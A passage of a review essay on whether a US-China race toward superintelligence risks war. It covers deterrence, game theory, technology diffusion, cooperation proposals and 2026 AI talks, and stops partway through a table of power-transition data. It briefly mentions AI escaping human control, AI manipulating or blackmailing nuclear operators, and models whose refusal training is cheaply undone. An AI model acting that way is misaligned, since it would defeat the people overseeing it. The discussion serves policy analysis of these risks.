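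Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous because the United States could lose it, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it had built. They think loss of control could be the worst outcome, since it could lead to human extinction.

They also agree that a race could lead to war, but much of their concern is about unplanned wars. A country losing ground might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Each side might also overestimate its chances because the balance of power had become hard to judge. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, since the victim might enter a crisis without knowing that its forces no longer worked properly.

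They are more doubtful about a deliberate preventive attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. These doubts mainly weaken the last step of the Manhattan Trap's argument, because a government may believe that a rival's project threatens its survival and still find no attack worth the consequences.

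Rendall and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a dangerous gain by the Soviet Union. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side could clearly see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The comparison with Cuba is limited, because President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and still chose a naval blockade over an air strike.

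They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. War seems more likely to start there than with a missile attack on a data centre in Tennessee, because the dispute over Taiwan already exists and an AI race would only have to make it worse.

Aschenbrenner expected the United States to build superintelligence first and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that, for this to work, China would first have to refrain from attacking. Then either China would have to give in to American pressure, or the United States would have to disarm it with acceptable losses. They recommend that the United States avoid provoking a race and share its safety research even if China offers nothing in return. The United States shared safety information with a rival during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about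 locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### What if a rival races anyway?

Defenders of a lead reply that holding back is safe only if the other side does the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

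Katzke and Futerman think the game is closer to the stag hunt. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state's average payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the two sides would need very little trust in each other to hold back.

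The numbers are only illustrative. Both games give 0 to a state that holds back while its rival races, so the defenders are right that restraint can harm a state. The two sides disagree about how good it is to race alone. Katzke and Futerman rate it far below mutual restraint because the lone racer might be attacked, might lose control of its AI, or might lose its democracy to the few people who control the system. If nuclear powers would rarely attack each other's AI programmes, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, racing alone looks better and restraint requires more trust.

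Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the first game by lowering the value of racing to 1 if the rival also races and to 3 if it does not. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Even in their revised game, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. This is plausible if China is not racing yet. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

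Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports the opposing view. Suppose the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build. The threat of war would reverse that choice only if it added more than ten percentage points to the risk of disaster from building, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it would add.

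Jervis recounts a similar American argument about the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme warned that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Jervis argues more generally that a state that can survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. The American advantage in compute provides some of that safety today, since a rival that broke an agreement to hold back would start with fewer and weaker chips. It would provide much less if a few months of secret work could produce superintelligence.

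## The view that an AI lead changes the balance of power less than expected

The Manhattan Trap depends on the premise that superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If it could not, China could come second in AI without putting its survival at risk, and would have much less reason to attack an American project. But the United States also could not count on becoming too strong for China to resist. Some scholars think nuclear weapons will still protect the countries that have them, and that a country gains little power from inventing AI until its firms and armed forces have learned to use it.

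### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon makes the nuclear argument in his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned it. Fearon starts from an observation by Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A weak state can therefore do terrible harm to a strong one even while losing on the battlefield.

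Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make the Kim family give up its nuclear programme. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, invading North Korea would still put cities at risk. North Korea is an imperfect test because it is allied with China and could badly damage Seoul with conventional weapons alone.

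Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

A rough formula, which is not Fearon's own, shows why. A state that would lose *D* in a nuclear war and values the thing in dispute at *V* will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to *V*/*D*. If Kim Jong Un values staying in power at half of what he would lose in a nuclear war, he will accept a risk of up to 50%. An American president who values removing him at a hundredth of what the United States would lose will accept up to 1%. The number of tanks, drones or AI systems on either side changes these limits only if it changes how much damage a nuclear war would do.

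In this account, nuclear weapons do not rule out war. Fearon thinks nuclear war becomes more likely as both sides care more intensely about a dispute, and he lists Taiwan as one place where both might care intensely. It is not obvious whether China or the United States would win an auction over Taiwan.

### Why a disarming first strike would be hard

An AI leader could escape this situation in two ways. It could destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, or stop nearly all of those the rival fired. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

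A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Even if AI analysed all the sensor data superbly, thousands of machines and people would still have to work as planned. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions. AI might improve its simulations, but they would still rest on many simplifications, and nobody could tell beforehand whether their results were right.

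Suppose a rival has 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the overall chance rises to 82%, which leaves an 18% risk of losing at least one city. An attacker that cannot test its system cannot know whether its true figure is 99% or 99.9%. In practice, the failures would not be independent, because one undetected software fault could let dozens of weapons escape.

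The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by building decoys and moving its launchers at random. If a commander chooses a launcher's next position by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. Suppose 100 real launchers are mixed with 900 decoys that look the same, and the attacker has enough missiles to hit 500 targets. On average, 50 real launchers will survive, however accurate the missiles are.

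The fullest treatment of this problem is Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), which examines sensor fusion, the combining of data from satellites, radar, sonar and other sources into one picture of where everything is. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the same title, reports Geist's view that forces can keep evading detection because they move, their surroundings are complex and the evidence about them is ambiguous. According to Fearon, Geist also argues that theoretical computer science shows the problem is unsolvable in practice, even with quantum computers.

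This last claim may be too strong as an argument about AI in general. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and an AI might locate most of a rival's launchers by approximation. But a disarming strike that destroyed only most of them would still be very risky, because each surviving launcher could destroy a city. Geist's argument therefore supports the claim that a disarming strike would remain risky better than it supports the claim that rivals can ignore improvements in surveillance.

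Fearon doubts that a cyberattack would remove the need to find every weapon. An attack could disable the communications a government uses to order a launch, or damage the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. But he argues that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could do so more strictly. Damage to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

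### Why a near-perfect defence would be harder still

Missile shields face the same problem of complexity, and an attacker has many ways to get around them. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably in flight. Decoys are cheaper than interceptors. A state that fears an AI will take over its missiles' guidance can program them before launch and cut off all later contact.

A state could also deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a state could not do the same with small nuclear weapons. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defence.

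These countermeasures might preserve deterrence but still make the world more dangerous. Nobody can recall a missile that accepts no messages after launch. A warhead hidden in a foreign port could fall into the wrong hands, or its discovery could start the crisis it was meant to deter. Fearon acknowledges that states may run serious risks as they restore their ability to retaliate, although he does not think this justifies an all-out race for AI.

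### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Nuclear weapons limit what a powerful state can do to a nuclear-armed rival. A separate argument holds that a lead in AI may not make a state much more powerful. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses in nearly every industry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading these technologies through their economies faster than others do, and that where a technology was invented matters much less.

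*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises the historical evidence. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States raised its productivity faster because machine tools and basic chemical processes spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. American firms then put computers to use across the economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

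Ding attributes these results mainly to education. A country needs a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a shoe factory or a hospital, as well as a few brilliant inventors. He thinks this favours the United States in AI, since China does worse on measures such as how far businesses have adopted digital technology. He therefore expects American success for reasons that have little to do with which country has the best model, and he criticises American officials for fixating on stopping advanced technology from leaking to China.

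If he is right, a lead of four to eight months in AI models matters little by itself. The gains from earlier technologies took decades to arrive, so a country that gets a model eight months late could still be the first to reorganise its factories around it. Countries that were falling behind would also have years to notice and to respond without war.

In the roundtable, Daniel Drezner objects that a general-purpose technology is hard to identify until it has transformed the economy. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. David Kang doubts that Japan is a good guide to China, because Japan had only about half as many people as the United States, while China has four times as many and could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that efficiency matters as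 well as size. China's economy is about 65% as large as the American one, whereas Japan's reached 71% in the early 1990s with output per person at about 85% of the American level.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the more important question of whether AI could drive its own spread. People took a generation to learn how to use earlier technologies, but AI can replace workers, so it might do the work of installing and adapting itself. Ding does not address this possibility in his reply. If AI agents can redesign a company's software and procedures in weeks, the country with the best agents may gain from them long before its schools have trained enough engineers.

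Fearon gives a reason to think that some of the delay would remain. Even if an AI designs a superb drone swarm, someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to train with the drones and change how they fight. These steps involve thousands of choices, and people disagree about them because some will lose money, jobs or influence. AI may help them choose faster, but it cannot remove the conflict between them.

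AI could still matter a great deal over ten or twenty years. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies Organski's power transition theory to AI. The theory treats national power as the product of a country's population, economy and government capacity to use both. The preprint proposes that AI changes these inputs, so scholars should not treat it as one more weapon or industry. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how large the changes will be.

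A small change in economic growth can move the date of a power transition by many years. Suppose China's economy is 65% as large as the American one and grows by 4% a year, while the United States grows by 2%. China will catch up in about 22 years. If AI raises American growth to 3% and does nothing for China, catching up will take about 45 years. If AI helps only China and raises its growth to 5%, catching up will take about 15. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an AI lead could affect the rivalry without a sudden breakthrough.

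The economic and nuclear arguments are in some tension. Ding and the power transition theorists think a larger economy makes a state more powerful, but Fearon thinks a larger economy gives a state little extra ability to invade or coerce a rival that has nuclear weapons. If both views are right, the country that uses AI best will gain wealth, customers and influence over international rules, but it will not be able to dictate to its main rival.

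### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the opposite possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the outcome depended largely on how fast AI moved from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, the leading project would probably complete the transition before any rival had begun it, and could then become strong enough to control the world. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. Ding's historical cases all involve slow change, so they cannot show what would happen if the transition were fast.

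Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe more specific threats to nuclear deterrence. They suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, pinpoint mobile launchers on land, or make missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", much the same as a decisive strategic advantage. They also think superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research, so the decisive weapon might be one nobody has yet imagined. They suggest that the sole owner of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs.

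The Aztecs, however, could not have destroyed Spanish cities in retaliation. The comparison works only if the rival has already lost its ability to retaliate because of superintelligence, which is the point in dispute.

Some of the technology that they fear is less speculative and does not require superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains how drones could keep constant watch on mobile launchers while algorithms combined their pictures with other data almost immediately. At sea, a country could detect submarines by placing sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. But a submarine may be hard to follow after it crosses a line of sensors, and a state that fears its submarines are no longer safe in the open ocean could hide them elsewhere. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the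 United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia in Lake Baikal.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe a lesser advantage called "subnuclear dominance", in which a state might be able to wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces while leaving its nuclear weapons intact. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed victim could answer such threats by raising the risk of nuclear war, at least where its most important interests were at stake. A threat to escalate would be less believable over a remote island or a trade dispute, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to threaten with.

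Fearon accepts that AI could matter a good deal in conventional war. He cites Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, and says that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. On balance, he guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they would face more accurate fire. He makes an exception for a state that could disable an enemy's communications while keeping its own secure, but he does not know whether this is realistic. An AI leader might therefore dominate many countries, or win a local war, without being able to dominate China.

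### Where Fearon's case depends on limits to AI

Fearon intends his argument to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence, but he proposes limits on what AI could do and assumes they hold. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, no policy would protect anyone, and it would make no sense to race for such power because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

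Some of his points hold under almost any assumption about AI. One warhead can still destroy a city, and a private coin toss remains unpredictable until someone acts on it. His argument that thousands of steps must go right in a disarming strike is also fairly robust, although a superintelligence might find a method with fewer steps.

Other countermeasures depend much more on the limits Fearon assumes on AI's abilities. Cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks works only if an AI cannot manipulate or blackmail the people who run them, and Fearon admits he is not sure what anyone could do about that. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities works only if the rival's AI cannot find them. His only answer to the suggestion that it could find them all is "That would really be something." He explicitly excepts AI that can control nearly everyone's mind, which he considers fanciful.

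Fearon's argument also requires the defender to have enough time. He says it does not depend critically on how soon advanced AI arrives, and he expects long delays between a new idea and a working weapon. But the same delays would affect countermeasures, since a country might need years to build more submarines or launchers. If its rival's AI could greatly improve surveillance with existing satellites and sensors, the defender might be vulnerable for some time, even if it could eventually restore its deterrent. This danger is greatest for a country that has relatively few weapons or keeps them in predictable places, and Fearon is confident only about states that have arranged their forces well.

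He takes no position on AI that escapes human control, so his argument does not address Rendall and colleagues' main worry. He worries most that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in preventing this, much as the Americans and Soviets both came to want fewer countries to have nuclear weapons.

### What leaders believe about AI

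Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may disagree with him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that the real pace and effects of AI matter less to stability than what leaders believe about them. A government might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears a disarming strike that is impossible. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race could become desperate, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

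He still doubts that such attacks are likely. AI would have to give leaders a motive for war, and deterrence would also have to fail. Leaders usually avoid war when they see large risks, and the danger of a war between great powers is obvious. China might also be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to steal or copy what it needed and put the technology to better use. This would make sense if Chinese leaders shared Ding's view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. An American monopoly would then worry them less than it worries many Americans.

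Fearon, too, thinks that a planned first strike is less likely than a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. False beliefs could make such a crisis worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. During a hype period, one government might overrate its ability to find enemy submarines, while its rival might overrate the danger to its own submarines.

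The rival's response could itself be dangerous. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may prepare to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in such risky ways, but there is little evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems. If the prediction is correct, Fearon's argument would make war less likely only to the extent that nuclear-armed governments believed it.

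Mueller advises a country that leads in AI to protect its AI programmes and reassure rivals, and also not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because the need to attract investment gives AI companies a strong incentive to raise them.

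## The view that rivals can keep the peace by making rules jointly

If war depends partly on what governments believe about each other's AI, as Mueller argues, rivals could make it less likely by telling each other more about their systems. They could also agree on limits that neither would accept alone. Supporters don't think the world needs a leader to make or enforce such rules. Snidal argues that two states can gain by sharing the burden of keeping order, but each has to know that the other is doing its part.

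### Cooperation without a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the postwar rules for trade and money. But he did not expect the rules to collapse as that power declined, because international institutions are harder to create than to keep. A government that leaves one loses its procedures and its record of past deals, and would have to bargain again to replace them.

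Keohane assumed, as his opponents did, that states look after their own interests. He thought they often miss deals that would benefit both sides because bargaining takes time and effort and neither can tell whether the other will cheat. Institutions can help, even without a world police force, by giving states a regular place to negotiate and collecting information about who is keeping the rules. They also link many agreements, so a government that breaks one will find it harder to get the next.

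The prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters how quickly states can detect cheating. Suppose two states play Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first game every year, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 4 for racing alone. Each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's. A state that cheats gains 1 this year. If its rival notices within the year and stops cooperating, the cheating state loses 1 in every later year, so restraint is the better choice if δ is at least one half. If the rival takes three years to notice, the cheating state gains 1 in each of those years, and δ has to be at least 0.79. Faster detection therefore makes cooperation possible between less patient governments.

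Keohane's evidence came mostly from rich market economies that were also allies. One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. It did little to stop panic buying in 1979 but did better in 1980, when it encouraged its members to draw on their oil stocks after Iraq attacked Iran. The United States and China are military rivals, so the Cold War is a closer comparison. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which could dictate to the other, agreed to limit missile defences and some nuclear launchers. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite.

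### When cooperation pays

Philip Root of RAND, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the AI race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, which they play only once, both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so they sabotage each other.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition makes cooperation possible in Keohane's argument. One way to reconcile Root's result with Keohane's argument is that the contest might end. If there is a 50% chance that one side will have won for good by next year, even a government with a δ of 0.9 should give next year's payoff a weight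 of only 0.45, which is below the one half it needs to cooperate.

Root's last model adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to dangerous groups or a loss of control. Cooperation then becomes possible, because both governments have a reason to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

A simple change to the earlier game, with numbers that are not Root's, shows how this could happen. Suppose each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by *d*, because it adds to a danger they share. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 by holding back too and 4 − *d* by racing, so it should hold back when *d* is more than 1. If the rival races, the country gets −*d* by holding back and 2 − 2*d* by racing, so it should hold back only when *d* is more than 2. When *d* is between 1 and 2, the game is a stag hunt, and each country needs some confidence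 that the other will hold back. When *d* is more than 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

In practice, governments would act on their own estimates of *d*. A frightening accident could raise both rivals' estimates at once. A government that thinks AI companies exaggerate the dangers will see little reason to hold back.

### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that no hegemon could control AI because too many countries and companies can develop it. They cite DeepSeek, which kept building competitive models despite American limits on chip sales. That example is weaker in late 2026 than it looked in 2025, since Chinese models still trail by months, possibly in part because of a chip shortage. Vaynman and Volpe also think a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out too many others, especially companies.

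They propose a "cartel" of the leading states and companies, which would agree on features required in military AI but not in civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips and separate networks, or explain their decisions in a form that auditors can read. Members would audit these systems and would supply military AI and security guarantees only to countries that adopted the same features, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy civilian nuclear technology.

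A shared rule that military drones must look different from civilian ones is meant to let rivals see what an army has. If an army's drones look like a delivery company's, its neighbour has to treat every delivery drone as a possible weapon. Once the neighbour can tell them apart, it can count the military ones, and the two governments could later agree to limit them.

Vaynman and Volpe give long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles in much the same way as the rockets that launched satellites. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles to hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. The silos protected the missiles from attack and also made them easy to tell apart from space rockets.

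Companies would join partly for money. Governments might pay more for certified systems, and a company outside the cartel could lose access to large markets. States could also share the cost of complying.

But the cartel would do little about the fear behind the Manhattan Trap. It would make military AI easier to see without limiting its power, and a company could still train a superintelligence in a civilian data centre. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. If they are wrong and one country pulls far ahead, watermarks on its drones may do little to reassure its rivals.

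### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, likewise expects gradual change. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no single step would give one country absolute power. He wrote the essay as an alternative to a proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want states to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

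Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.

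Mazarr's plan centres on resilience. The United States would disperse and defend its data centres, improve its cybersecurity, and prepare power grids and other essential services to keep running after an attack. Mazarr compares this to the secure second-strike capabilities of the Cold War. A country that expects to survive its rival's worst attack and retaliate has less reason to attack out of fear.

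Much of this does not depend on trust. For example, one country can build a sturdier power grid whether or not the other keeps its promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar plan for getting through the transition to AGI safely without trying to win the race or slow it. But such policies work without the other side's consent, so they are hardly joint rules.

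Some of these measures could also alarm a rival. China might see American spending to avoid falling behind as an attempt to get ahead. Mueller points out that a country can't both make its AI programme as safe as possible from attack and leave it vulnerable in order to reassure its rival. He thinks most protective measures are still worthwhile, because measures such as a backup power supply don't threaten anyone.

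### Promising not to use a lead against others' survival

A leader might also try to reassure its rivals while keeping its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use AI to threaten their survival as countries, even if it could. They call this feared use of AI "trampling".

A promise alone is weak because a country may later have reason to break it. A decisive strategic advantage would make this commitment problem worse. A penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today might mean little to a country that has become vastly richer and stronger. A leader who means the promise today may also become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

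A government can try to make its promise to a rival credible by exposing itself to a penalty for breaking it. The rival should believe the promise only if the penalty is larger than what an aggressive government would gain at the rival's expense by breaking it. The usual penalties are probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and a dominant state would have less to fear from other governments.

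Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would also gladly pay to avoid a preventive attack and be free to dominate everyone later. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more to it than dominance, and whoever held them would have to be safe from American pressure.

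A more ambitious idea is to make it impossible for the United States to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. American companies could train their models to respect that sovereignty and refuse to help with an attack, even if the government asked. At present, developers cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training. The model might also help to build a successor without the restriction, or make a scientific discovery that people could turn into a weapon without its help.

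Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not satisfy a government that was sure the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to trample it, but a government is unlikely to be sure. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of China being trampled is 10%. Assurances that cut the 40% to 20% would reduce the overall chance to 5%, which might be low enough to make waiting look better than war with a nuclear power.

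In Mueller's view, actions count for more than words, and foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A president who promised restraint while his official policy was "global AI dominance" would have trouble persuading Beijing.

### The problem of checking

The main objection to all these proposals is that AI is hard to inspect. A nuclear inspector can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's tanks and aircraft. An AI inspector might need to see a model's code, its training data and how people use it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI therefore lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

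They expect the problem to get worse. AI could let an army convert a fleet of commercial drones to military use in hours instead of months. A cargo ship that steers itself would need no crew, so it could carry hidden missiles and look the same as any other cargo ship.

The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose would identify military systems by watermark, but a missing watermark would not show that a system is civilian, because a government that meant to cheat would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe reply that rules made early are hard to evade later. Iran, they say, found it much harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But Iran needed special plants to enrich uranium, whereas a government cheating on an AI agreement could use the same data centres it uses for everything else.

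Inspectors could instead look for data centres. Patell and Guest divide the task into checking that known AI systems are safe for others and checking that there are no secret ones. The second check might require an international system for tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States. China would presumably have to accept the same. Chips that enforce limits on their own use might make inspections less intrusive, but the technology could take several years to develop. Counting chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

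Governments can also start with agreements that need little checking. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules to prevent accidents between their warships in 1972. Neither agreement limited weapons. Each side had its own reasons to comply and could usually see whether the other did. The first American and Chinese steps on AI have been of this kind.

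### Calls to pace AI development

Some of the pressure for joint rules comes from within the industry. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

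Coordination would let a company slow down without competitors overtaking it. Evaluators inside each company could supply the information that Keohane thought cooperation needed. But the two promises came from American companies, and they would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials trusted the evaluators and learned what they found. Companies would also find it much easier to keep a promise to admit evaluators than one to slow down.

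### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under their existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported that Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Bessent also announced plans for an emergency hotline.

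Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders had also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

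Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would be broader than Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's own words were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that he wanted AI always to remain under human control.

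No written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a ten-second glance would count as "involved", and nobody has said which operations are "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

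The AI dialogue was due to resume on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced. The known result of the November meetings is an unwritten understanding about military decisions, which adds to September's agreement to set up a warning channel. Neither limits how fast the two countries develop AI or how much compute they may use.

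The two countries continued to compete throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese users in other countries, and China objected. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead. This fits Keohane's view that governments need to cooperate because their interests conflict. But the agenda for the talks has so far not included the largest conflict, which is over who will lead in AI.

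The two governments also disagree about who should make wider rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

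## What past power transitions show

Political scientists have been counting power transitions and wars for about half a century. Their counts are relevant to all four views of what an AI lead would do, but these counts differ from each other more than popular accounts suggest.

### The War Ledger

Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) was the first large statistical test, comparing Organski's power transition theory with balance-of-power theory. Balance-of-power theory predicts that wars break out when one state is well ahead, and that the stronger state starts them. Under power transition theory, wars should come when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state.

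They measured a country's power by its total economic output, and treated two countries as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. They counted only wars in which major powers fought on both sides with heavy losses and the loser gave up land or people. Four wars after 1860 qualified: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They then examined pairs of countries in periods of about two decades, which gave 20 observations among the few strongest states, which they called contenders.

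| Relation between the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
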